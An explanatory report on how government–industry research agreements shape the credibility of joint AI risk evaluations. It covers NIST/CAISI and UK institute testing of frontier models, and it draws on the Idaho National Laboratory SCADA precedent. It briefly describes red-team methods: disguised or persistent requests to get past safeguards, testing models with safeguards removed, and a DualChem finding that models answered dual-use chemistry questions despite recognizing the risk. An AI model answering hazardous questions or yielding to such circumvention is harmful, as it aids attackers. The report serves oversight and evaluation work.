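# What government lab and industry research agreements teach about joint AI risk evaluation

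## What these agreements are and what makes a joint assessment believable

Government laboratories in the United States have worked with private companies under formal research agreements since the 1980s. Each agreement specifies who supplies staff and money, who owns the inventions, what each side keeps secret and what either side may publish. The best-known form is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, facilities and results, but the partner receives no federal money.

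Most cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) aim at a product, but some research agreements have covered joint risk assessments, in which a product's maker and a government body both take part in studying its dangers. Governments now use similar agreements to test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing center within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST described the work as "deep collaboration and exploratory research". In a joint assessment, the company knows the product better than anyone and also has the most to lose from a bad result, so readers need to examine the terms of the agreement to judge how far to trust the finding.

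### National laboratories and FFRDCs

A national laboratory is a government-owned research laboratory, usually run by a contractor for the Department of Energy, which has 17 of them (Department of Energy, 2025). Most are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are run by universities, nonprofit organizations or industrial firms and do long-term research for a sponsoring agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2017), they are meant to give agencies research capabilities that neither the government nor the private sector can supply effectively alone. Federal agencies committed about $13.2 billion to FFRDCs in fiscal year 2020, including $7.6 billion from the Department of Energy (NIST, *Federal Laboratory Technology Transfer Fiscal Year 2020*, 2022).

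Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC has more access than an ordinary contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, it must be objective and independent, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms, and it may take outside work only when the private sector cannot do the job. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's overhauled *Research and Development Contracting* (2025) gives these rules their own subpart. These duties are useful for a risk assessment, though the FFRDC discloses its affairs to the sponsoring agency and not to the public.

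Companies come to the laboratories for equipment and expertise they cannot buy elsewhere. *Guide to Partnering with DOE's National Laboratories* (Furey, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2016) lists what a CRADA partner gains: access to a laboratory's technology and specialists, an option to negotiate a license to the laboratory's inventions (which can be an exclusive license within a field of use), and temporary protection for commercially valuable results. A typical project at Sandia National Laboratories changed the shape of microneedles so that they draw fluid from under the skin faster (Sandia Lab News, 2024). Sandia signed 72 new CRADAs in fiscal year 2024, its second-highest total ever and about twice the yearly number in the early 2000s.

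### How Congress created the CRADA

Three laws made these partnerships possible. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980 set up offices at federal laboratories to handle technology transfer, which means moving inventions and know-how from the laboratories into wider use. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 authorized CRADAs, but only for laboratories that the government operates. This excluded contractor-run laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratories and most of the Energy Department's other laboratories. The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 extended the authority to contractor-run laboratories and made technology transfer part of their mission.

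Later changes mostly made CRADAs faster to sign or more attractive to business. The Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), the order that now governs CRADAs at its laboratories, lists several of them. A 1995 law gave partners the option of an exclusive license to inventions that laboratory employees make under the agreement. A defense law passed in 2000 for fiscal year 2001 allowed agencies to accept one annual plan instead of a separate work statement for each project. Another law passed that year required the department's laboratories to have an ombudsman for complaints from outside partners.

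### One CRADA from proposal to final report

A company that wants to work with a contractor-run Department of Energy laboratory first agrees with it on a joint work statement, a short document that sets out the project's purpose, scope and funding, and each party's responsibilities. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*, the government side may contribute people, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, with or without reimbursement. The company may contribute all of these as well as money.

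The Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016), an earlier version of the order, allowed a company to pay the full cost of a project but still required it to collaborate in the research. When the research is a test of the company's own product, a requirement like this means the company must take part in the test. An evaluator who wanted the company to hand over the product and stay away would be better served by a different contract.

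The laboratory's contractor next sends the agreement and the work statement to the department, which by statute has 30 days to approve them, request specific changes or refuse. If it refuses or requests changes, it must explain why in writing. No CRADA can take effect until the department approves both documents or waives the requirement. Laboratories that the government runs itself follow a lighter procedure, in which the director presents the agreement and the agency head can reserve 30 days to reject or modify it.

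Under the August 2026 order, the department can also let a contractor approve low-risk projects on its own if the work fits a scope the department has already approved. The contractor reports what it has signed, and the department must withdraw this power immediately if it finds misuse. Projects with a higher national security risk still need departmental review. A study of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon would very likely need that review.

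Standard wording makes these agreements faster to set up. For small projects, the Department of Energy uses a uniform text, the *Short-Form Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2016). It includes a warning in capital letters that most changes will need approval and will probably delay the start. A company that wants unusual terms, such as a special rule on who may publish a safety finding, will therefore probably have to wait longer to begin.

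Work starts once the approvals and any money due from the company have arrived. If the company is paying, the laboratory usually holds an advance. For example, the CRADA text of BOTTLE, a research consortium on plastics, requires an advance of about 90 days of funds and allows termination for failure to pay. During the project, each side marks its confidential information, and the laboratory must protect what the company has marked.

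Each party can generally claim the inventions of its own employees, while the government keeps a free license to use them. The laboratory may withhold commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years, and in some cases longer. Even if the project ends early, the contractor must send a final technical report, with any restrictions marked on it, to the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

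### Other agreements, and how common CRADAs are

A CRADA is one of several ways a company can work with a laboratory. The table compares it with four others, drawing on Furey and colleagues and a guide from the 2000s by Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

| Agreement | Purpose | Who pays | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | Joint research | Both sides share the cost, or the company pays all of it | The laboratory may withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years |
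| Memorandum of understanding | Ground rules for talks, usually before a fuller agreement | Neither side commits resources | None, and normally no protection for secrets |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Confidential exchange of information | Neither side commits resources | None; secrecy normally lasts at least three years |
| Strategic Partnership Project (formerly "work for others") | The laboratory performs a defined task for the company | The company pays the full cost | The company can often keep the data private indefinitely |
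| Non-proprietary user agreement | Outside researchers use a laboratory's equipment | Each side covers its own cost | Open; the laboratory expects the users to publish |

The last two rows show that payment and secrecy are closely linked. A company that pays a laboratory in full to test its product can often keep the result secret permanently, while researchers who use the equipment for free are expected to publish. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2018), a Strategic Partnership Project, unlike a CRADA, is for a partner that wants a technical service and does not intend to do joint research. Paid projects have also been more common than CRADAs. In fiscal year 2014, the laboratories had 2,021 paid projects for non-federal clients and 702 CRADAs, according to the Department of Energy's *Report on Technology Transfer Activities* (2016).

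Oak Ridge treated a memorandum of understanding as a nonbinding indication that the parties hoped to sign a firmer agreement later. Government departments also use these memoranda with each other. In a memorandum with the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy (2024) recorded that the AI Safety Institute existed in part to carry out "direct evaluations of advanced AI models".

The latest government-wide count of CRADAs, by NIST, covers fiscal year 2020. There were 13,271 active agreements that year, up from 11,119 in 2016, although the number of new ones signed each year fell from 5,027 to 3,937 over the same period. Of the active agreements, 8,144 were "traditional" CRADAs for joint research, and the rest served special purposes such as material transfer or technical assistance. The Defense Department had 6,962, more than half of the total, followed by the Commerce Department with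 2,014 and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 1,587. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Knowledge and Technology Transfer* (2026) notes that NIST has not released a newer summary. Some agencies publish more recent figures; the Department of the Interior (2026) had 31 CRADAs in fiscal year 2025.

### A commercial contract in a second use

Congress designed the CRADA to bring federal technology to market, and the statute still reflects that purpose. Laboratory directors must give special consideration to small firms and prefer companies that promise to manufacture in the United States. An agency can keep results secret for longer if a technology needs more time "to reach commercialization". The conflict-of-interest provision also focuses on deals. It directs agencies to review their standards of conduct for cases such as employees who negotiate licenses or CRADAs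 with the government, but it does not address scientists whose laboratory hopes for further work from the company it is testing.

Judging a partner's product is therefore a second use of a CRADA. The law permits it, since the definition covers any "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission, and safety testing can fit. But keeping the data confidential for five years can do more harm in this setting. If a new microneedle works badly, the company and the laboratory lose some time and money, and the confidentiality does little harm to anyone else. If an AI model gives real help to someone who wants to make a pathogen, the people at risk are not parties to the contract, and it does nothing to protect their interest in the result.

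Some agencies openly state the limits of a research agreement. NIST's ARIA program measures the behavior of AI models that outside organizations submit. It does not use a CRADA, but its *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* also treats the tests as exploratory research and rules out their use for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". Those terms may make it easier for developers to take part, but they also mean that taking part is not evidence that a model passed.

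### What evaluators look for in an AI model

A dual-use technology serves legitimate purposes and can also do serious harm. A model that helps a hospital find flaws in its own network can help an intruder find the same flaws, and much of the biology that vaccine researchers need can also help someone planning an attack. In a dual-use risk assessment, evaluators try to establish how much a model would add to what a malicious person could already do with search engines, textbooks and other software. They usually look separately at what the model can do and at whether its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, prevent malicious people from using those capabilities.

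Evaluators can ask the model expert questions or give it a practical task in a closed environment, such as breaking into a test network. They can also compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. They test the safeguards by trying to get around them with disguised or persistent requests. Each result applies to one version of the model with a particular set of tools and safeguards, so a later update can make it outdated.

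A single successful demonstration can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a report that evaluators found nothing is only as strong as their search. Suppose they make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. By the usual statistical rule, the 95 percent upper limit on the true success rate is about three divided by the number of attempts, or 1 percent here. That is a high rate for a model with millions of users, and the calculation covers only the kinds of attempts the evaluators thought to make, while a skilled attacker may try others.

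### Five questions about a joint finding

How much belief a joint finding deserves depends mainly on the answers to five questions:

1. Did the evaluators have enough access?
2. Who chose the tests?
3. Who could change or stop the finding?
4. Can an outsider check it?
5. Do adverse findings come out?

Evaluators with access only to the public version of an AI model learn how well its safeguards hold up, but rather little about what the model could do without them. To learn that, they may need a version with the safeguards off, enough computing time to test it thoroughly, and company staff who will answer questions. The CRADA statute allows a company to share all of this but sets no minimum, so the level of access depends on what the parties wrote into the work statement.

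A developer that can choose the tests can get a flattering result without cheating, by steering the work toward weaknesses it has already fixed. Excluding the developer also has a drawback, because its engineers often know best where the model is strong. Readers need to know who made the final decision on the tests, and whether the evaluators could add more after seeing the first results. A CRADA gives the company a say from the start, because the parties fix the scope by agreement in advance.

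A partner can have the power to alter a finding through pre-publication review, which is the right to read a report before release and ask for deletions, delay or changes. A review limited to trade secrets threatens the finding much less than one that covers the conclusions. Funding can have a similar effect. Under terms like BOTTLE's, a company that dislikes the early results could withhold its next payment and give the laboratory grounds to end the project. The department requires a final report even after early termination, which offers some protection, but a report on half-finished tests may not be very informative.

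Outside checking is hard to arrange. The statute forbids disclosing a partner's trade secrets, and there are also good reasons to withhold test material, because detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker and a developer could train its next model on the answers. A second team with the same access can sometimes do the checking instead. Without one, readers have to rely on the evaluators' reputation, and should probably give less weight to a claim of low risk if it comes without the methods, the number of attempts and the test conditions.

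Whether adverse findings get published is a separate question, because a report can reach its final version unaltered and still stay in a government file. Neither the CRADA statute nor the Energy Department's order requires anyone to publish a finding against the partner's product. A series of favorable public reports offers little reassurance unless the reader knows how many assessments the laboratory began. Agencies must keep a record of every CRADA they sign, and those records could help produce such a count. But NIST's public totals do not separate risk assessments from product development, so outsiders cannot use them to work out how many assessments ended without a published result.

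## The agreements under which governments test frontier AI models

The US government tests frontier AI models under agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the full text of any of these agreements, so most public knowledge of the terms comes from two NIST announcements, in August 2024 and May 2026. The UK government also tests models before release, under arrangements that are only partly public. The most detailed public contract is a CRADA template that NIST wrote in 2023 for a consortium on AI safety. It gives a good idea of the terms NIST wanted for joint safety research, but it leaves the most sensitive model tests to separate agreements.

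### The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. The parties also planned joint research on how to measure models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute intended to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

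Testing before release lets the developer fix a problem or hold the model back, but evaluators may have little time, and the version they test may differ from the one customers get. Testing after release covers the product people use, and evaluators can return to it when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. NIST did not announce a minimum testing period. It also did not define a "major" model, so it is unclear whether the agreements cover, for example, a minor update that makes a model much better at hacking.

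Outsiders can also infer less from a memorandum of understanding than from a CRADA. Anyone who knows that a laboratory signed a CRADA can look up the default terms in the statute, including the government's license to inventions and the five-year limit on withholding results. A memorandum has no comparable defaults, and could be a two-page statement of intent or a long document with further contracts attached. NIST's wording does suggest that the institute could only advise the companies, since it mentions giving them feedback on "potential safety improvements" but no power to require any.

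### The renegotiation and the 2026 agreements

The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main AI policy document. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson called the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing" and confirmed that they now rest on updated memoranda.

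NIST did not list the clauses that changed, but it described the purpose differently. In 2024 it presented the work as research on AI safety. In 2026 its stated aims were to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and keep officials informed about what AI can do and how countries are competing over it. A center that helps the government follow that competition may have reasons to keep a finding private even when the developer would not mind its release.

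The 2026 announcement gave more detail about how the tests work. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators measure directly what a model could do for an attacker who gets around its refusals or steals it. Because developers may not always do this, and NIST did not identify the developers or tests concerned, readers of a particular finding still need to know which version the evaluators had.

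The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes and which includes national security experts from several agencies. Their expertise is useful because few people outside the weapons programs can judge whether an answer about a weapon is correct. Classification also prevents some of the people who know the results from discussing them in public.

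By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not break down this total by developer, model or type of risk, or disclose how many evaluations found a serious problem. The total could include 40 different models or repeated tests of far fewer.

### The announcement that disappeared

The May 2026 details did not stay online for long. On May 11, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the link to the Commerce Department's announcement led to an error page. The link later redirected to CAISI's website. The reason was unclear, and neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions. In July, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the department had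 removed the material without explanation.

A copy stored on the day of release preserves the full announcement, so its content is not in doubt. The email bulletin that NIST sent to subscribers contains only the first two paragraphs, which name the three companies and mention the renegotiation. It leaves out the versions with reduced safeguards, the classified work and the number of evaluations.

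The removal does not show that the agreements ended, and two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. The episode shows why a press release is a weak substitute for a contract, because officials can withdraw a web page without telling anyone and the parties can change the agreement without announcing it. The public learned that the 2024 memoranda had been renegotiated only because CAISI chose to mention it when announcing new partners.

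A lawsuit over another AI testing document suggests that a request for the full agreements would meet resistance. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act for information about the framework, its legal authority and the participating companies, as the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains.

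The government declined to produce the key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, described the government's list of withheld records in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The 30 records total 60 pages and include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 are messages to AI labs about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The government's grounds for withholding the records included national security, confidential commercial information and the privacy of internal deliberations.

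The framework is a separate document from CAISI's agreements with developers, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal. Still, officials could probably raise the same commercial and security objections to releasing the agreements, which concern named companies and unreleased products.

### How the Energy and Commerce Departments divide the work

The two departments that do much of this testing have published their agreement with each other, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding*. They signed it in July and August 2024, shortly before the first agreements with developers. The table shows how they divided the evaluations.

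| Type of threat | Energy Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Leads classified and unclassified evaluations | No role listed |
| Chemical and biological | Performs classified and unclassified evaluations | Leads unclassified evaluations |
| Cyber, autonomy and loss of control | No role listed | Leads unclassified evaluations |

Here, autonomy means a model's ability to act without human direction, and loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop it. The division of responsibility is clear for nuclear threats, but both departments test models for chemical and biological threats, and the memorandum does not specify whose judgment prevails if they disagree.

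The Commerce Department leads negotiations with companies over access to models on behalf of both departments, so the unpublished agreements with developers also matter to scientists at the national laboratories. If the Commerce Department accepts a short testing period or a version of the model with the safeguards on, a laboratory's nuclear specialists may have to work within the same limits, which their laboratory did not negotiate.

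The Energy Department also limits what it shares with the Commerce Department. Commerce staff can receive its classified conclusions only if they have a security clearance and a need to know, and only "as necessary and appropriate". The Energy Department promises its best effort to provide time on its supercomputers and classified cloud systems. Each department pays its own costs.

The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations. It lasts five years, and a department that wants to leave should give at least 30 days' notice. If the departments need to exchange a company's proprietary information, their lawyers have to negotiate any further agreement needed to protect it. The departments planned joint press releases and a website about their cooperation, but the memorandum has no clause on publishing evaluation results.

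### The UK agreements

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also depends on voluntary access. One of the few published agreements is the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. It is mostly a general statement of cooperation, but in a section on the exchange of technical information, OpenAI and the government agree to work together to understand and reduce security risks. They "may" expand the institute's existing partnership with OpenAI, for example through a new program for sharing technical information or joint research on safety.

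The memorandum is voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which allows for a separate contract on matters such as confidentiality or access to unreleased models. It does not identify any such contract, and it sets no testing period, minimum level of access or rule on publication.

Testers can easily lose access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had completed its own review, according to a Politico story covered in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House reportedly wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the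 second time in a month.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give the institute early access. The obstacle was a third party, the US government, and a better contract between the institute and the developers might not have removed it. A country that relies on testing foreign companies' models also needs some understanding with those companies' home government.

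Even so, voluntary access has produced findings that the public can read. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with several of their 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none by CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that the UK institute was better at the work. The difference could also come from the terms of the agreements, since CAISI may have found similar problems and reported them only in private. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without seeing the agreements.

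### The consortium CRADA, clause by clause

NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 to bring companies and other organizations into joint research. Applicants sent letters of interest, and NIST asked those it accepted to sign a consortium CRADA (Federal Register, 2023). NIST has since renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and broadened its scope to include measurement, innovation and investment, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Members still sign a CRADA. The consortium's 2023 CRADA template is the only public one written for AI safety work.

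**Inventions (clause 5.1).** Members give inventions from the joint work to the public domain, whereas the usual CRADA lets each party claim what its own employees invent. This benefits safety research. If members develop a better way to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, anyone can use it, including the developer's critics, and no member can stop a rival evaluator from repeating a test by refusing to license the method. The drawback is that a company with a valuable testing technique may prefer to develop it alone.

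Clause 4.5 of the template allows 30 days for reviewing a publication before its release. This gives members time to spot their own confidential information, and it is much shorter than the five years for which a laboratory can withhold protected results under an ordinary CRADA. The review's effect on a safety finding depends on whether members use it only to protect secrets or also to argue for softer conclusions.

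Consortium members may not publish before NIST does. This prevents a company from announcing a favorable result early and presenting it as the consortium's view. It also gives NIST control over when bad news comes out. A university team that finds a serious weakness has to wait for NIST, even if its draft is ready and contains nothing confidential. The rule works well if NIST publishes promptly, but not if NIST is slow or comes under political pressure to stay silent.

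Clause 6.2 lets a member leave the consortium with 30 days' notice. In a large consortium, one company's departure may do little harm, because the others can continue the research. The same clause would be far more serious in a test of a single developer's model, because the developer could give notice after seeing worrying early results, and the evaluators would have a month to finish before they lost the model. A good testing agreement would probably need to let evaluators complete and report any evaluation they have started.

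**No endorsement (clauses 7.4 and 7.5).** NIST does not endorse members' products or evaluate commercial products under the agreement. These terms are not specific to AI, and the CRADA template for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, where companies work with the government on computer security, has almost the same wording. The terms stop a developer from presenting its membership as a sign that its models are safe. They also make the consortium a poor place to test a model that is on sale, since the test would evaluate a commercial product.

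Under clause 4.6, tests of specific models take place under separate agreements if the tests have national security implications. For example, the public contract doesn't govern a test of whether a particular company's model could help build a weapon. The consortium can still do general work, such as developing test methods and guidance.

The members include companies that compete with each other, and no developer would want its rivals to see an unreleased model with the safeguards off. Rules that favor public inventions and shared publications also fit badly with detailed questions about pathogens or nuclear weapons. Some evaluators need security clearances, which most members' staff do not have. A two-party agreement can deal with these problems more easily.

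The drawback is that the public terms do not cover the tests that matter most to the public. A reader cannot assume that the agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI limit review to 30 days just because the consortium CRADA does. The separate agreement could give the developer a longer review, a right to delete conclusions or no review at all. The clause could also apply very widely, because frontier models are general-purpose and almost any thorough test of one will touch on hacking, chemistry or biology. If NIST reads "national security implications" broadly, the consortium will rarely test a specific frontier model.

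In August 2024, less than a year after NIST founded the consortium, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda that look like the kind of separate agreement clause 4.6 allows for. But NIST did not describe them that way when it announced them, and the clause does not specify what form such an agreement must take.

### A CRADA for building tests

The government has also used a CRADA to develop tests with a company that does not make frontier models. Scale AI, which builds systems for testing and evaluating AI, signed one with the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The first benchmark from the agreement came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). By then the institute had been renamed twice and was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

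The product, DualChem, is a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

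Under this arrangement, no developer could steer the test toward areas where its model was safe, which is a risk when a government tests under an agreement with one. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale was not measuring a model of its own. Scale has a different commercial interest, since it hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields.

The DualChem questions are not public. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that this was essential because models do better on widely distributed tests, which they may have seen in training. The secrecy makes the scores more meaningful, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are good. A CRADA like this covers only the test, so CAISI still needs an agreement with the developer to run DualChem on an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

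### What outsiders can learn about the terms

The next table compares the consortium CRADA with the US agreements with developers.

| Term | Consortium CRADA | Agreements with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Separate agreements for tests with national security implications | Before and after release, often with reduced safeguards; no public minimum |
| Inventions | Public domain | Not public |
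| Review before publication | 30 days | Not public |
| Who publishes first | NIST | Not public |
| Notice to leave | 30 days | Not public |
| Endorsement of products | None | Not public |

Outsiders know more about evaluators' access to models than about the other terms of these agreements. They can be fairly confident that government evaluators sometimes receive unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which is more than most independent researchers get. They cannot find out how long the evaluators have for testing, how much computing power they can use, or whether a developer can refuse a particular test. They also do not know who makes the final decision on which tests to run.

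The most important gap in the public record is who can change or stop a finding. Public information doesn't show whether developers can remove trade secrets from a report, reject its conclusions or do neither. It also doesn't show who inside the government can intervene, a question that has become more pressing now that, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office.

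No public information indicates that anyone must act on what the evaluators find, either. Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. The release of a model after a government test therefore does not show that the evaluators considered it safe, because they may have found a problem that the developer decided to accept.

CAISI could publish a blank template for its agreements with developers, perhaps with the security annexes removed. Some secrecy about the agreements is reasonable, since a full text might reveal how a developer protects an unreleased model or which classified facility holds it, but these details have little to do with the rules on review, publication and withdrawal. NIST published such rules for its consortium, and the Energy Department publishes standard CRADA texts without exposing any partner's secrets.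 The companies might object that a public template would make it harder to negotiate individual terms, but CAISI could address this by listing any departures from the standard text.

Evaluators can also fill part of the gap by stating in their reports which version they tested, how long they had it, who chose the tests and what the developer asked them to change. Readers can then judge a finding without seeing the contract. CAISSI does not currently provide this information either, because it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

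## How Idaho National Laboratory tested companies' control systems

Starting in 2003, Idaho National Laboratory searched for weaknesses in control systems, the computer systems that run power grids, pipelines and other infrastructure. The vendors that made them took part voluntarily, under CRADAs or nondisclosure agreements. This is probably the closest well-documented precedent for the government's testing of frontier AI models, because a government laboratory tried to work out how an attacker could use a company's product to cause serious harm, the company helped, and both sides kept the details confidential. Vendors fixed many of their products as a result, but the utilities that bought those products got much less help in judging any particular one.

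### The National SCADA Test Bed

A control system monitors and operates physical equipment, such as the valves in a pipeline or the breakers in an electric grid. The most common type in the energy industry is supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which lets operators in a control room run equipment at distant sites. An attacker who took over a SCADA system could cause blackouts or damage machinery. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, called the security of control systems a national priority.

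The Energy Department created the National SCADA Test Bed to find weaknesses in control systems before attackers did. In fiscal year 2007 the program involved five national laboratories and had a budget of $10 million, according to GAO. Idaho National Laboratory tested control systems for this program and for a separate one run by the Department of Homeland Security. Across the two programs, GAO counted 13 Idaho assessments of vendors' products and 10 at sites where companies were using them.

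Few vendors could have built Idaho's facilities themselves. The laboratory has its own transmission network, with 61 miles of high-voltage line, and can separate parts of it from the public grid to test equipment safely. In 2007 its scientists hacked the control system of a large diesel generator and made the machine destroy itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Idaho lab concentrates on cyber-security* (2011). Industry leaders had doubted for years that a cyberattack could cause physical damage.

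### One assessment from contract to retest

A vendor first signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or a nondisclosure agreement with Battelle Energy Alliance, the contractor that runs the laboratory. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Common Cyber Security Vulnerabilities Observed in Control System Assessments* (2008), the vendor supplied hardware, software and technical support, and the laboratory wrote the test plan, ran the tests and reported the results. Hank Kenchington, who managed the Test Bed for the Energy Department, told the trade magazine *Automation World* that vendors covered about half the cost (Iversen 2008).

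The laboratory and the vendor then agreed on a list of targets, each a goal that a real attacker might pursue. The laboratory ranked the targets by their importance to the system's operation and spent more time testing those at the top. It also worked with the vendor to assemble a version of the product that resembled what most customers used. This was difficult because every installation included some custom work.

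Under Idaho National Laboratory's *Vendor System Vulnerability Testing Test Plan*, the vendor received a baseline report before the in-depth tests and could recommend more secure settings. This let the researchers concentrate on problems that better settings would not solve. However, the system they then tested may have been safer than those at utilities that had never changed their settings.

The main tests lasted two or three months and took up to 900 hours of researchers' time, or about 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. Idaho's researchers collected information about the product's design and configuration from the vendor, and often assumed that an attacker had already got past the outer defenses, so that they could spend their limited hours on the product itself. AI evaluators make a similar choice when they ask for a model with its safeguards switched off.

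At the end, the laboratory gave the vendor a report that described the effect of each weakness and proposed a way to reduce the risk. After the vendor made changes, the laboratory tested the system again. It usually visited a utility that had installed the product, too, to check whether the laboratory findings applied in real use. A site visit lasted two or three weeks and took up to 300 researcher-hours. The team tested backup or duplicate systems because testing a live one could have interrupted service.

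### Pooled findings without names

The agreements gave vendors and utilities the right to control who saw the findings. Some vendors shared the results with their customers, while others felt that any disclosure could expose those customers to attack. Both views are reasonable. A utility that knows about a weakness can build extra defenses around it. But if the weakness is published, attackers can also use it until the utility installs a software fix, which often takes a long time because the utility must test the fix first and cannot easily shut its systems down.

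Idaho combined the findings from many assessments and published them without names. *Lessons Learned from Cyber Security Assessments of SCADA and Energy Management Systems* (Fink, Spencer and Wells, 2006) covered ten assessments from late 2004 to early 2006. The 2008 report covered 16 Test Bed assessments from 2003 through 2007, and Idaho National Laboratory's *NSTB Assessments Summary Report* (2010) covered 24 from 2003 through 2009. The researchers grouped similar findings, removed details that could identify a product and recommended general remedies. They treated a weakness as common only if it appeared in at least two assessments.

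The two-assessment rule made it harder to trace a finding to a vendor and drew attention to industry-wide problems. It also excluded any weakness, however severe, that Idaho had found in only one product. That weakness might have been the most important finding for a utility that owned the product, but the utility would learn of it only if the vendor chose to share it.

Fink and colleagues also reported how many assessments had looked for each type of weakness. An entry of 3/5 meant that five assessments had examined an area and three had found a problem. Without the second number, readers cannot tell whether a weakness was rare or evaluators had seldom looked for it.

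In 2008 Idaho National Laboratory warned that a system might have weaknesses that the report on it did not list. Limited funding and the complexity of the products kept its researchers from testing everything, and they chose different targets each time. They also named areas that no Test Bed assessment had examined thoroughly, including the electronic safety systems that can limit damage and the process of restoring a system after an attack. The 2008 report lists no common weaknesses in either area, and without this explanation readers could easily have concluded that few existed.

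*Access Denied*, an Idaho National Laboratory fact sheet for potential customers, stated that every system the laboratory had tested for previous clients had been vulnerable to attack. A utility could reasonably conclude that its own system had weaknesses too, but it could not learn what they were or whether a competing product would be safer.

### The Siemens assessments of 2011

Idaho National Laboratory's *Siemens-INL SCADA System Assessments* (2013) reports the findings Siemens received after the laboratory tested two of the company's products for power utilities under a single CRADA. Tests of the first product ran from April 6 to June 30, 2011, and produced 37 findings. The team scored each finding on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard 0-to-10 severity scale. The summary gives a range of 3.5 to 9.3 for these findings, but the results table includes one item scored 10.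 Tests of the second product ran from July 24 to November 15 and produced 32 findings, with scores from 3.0 to 9.3.

These totals do not show that the second product was safer. The laboratory had agreed on different targets for the two products, and a longer search of either might have found more. Siemens had also set up the first system to represent a typical installation, but without the network protections a utility would normally have around it, so the same weakness could be more or less serious in practice.

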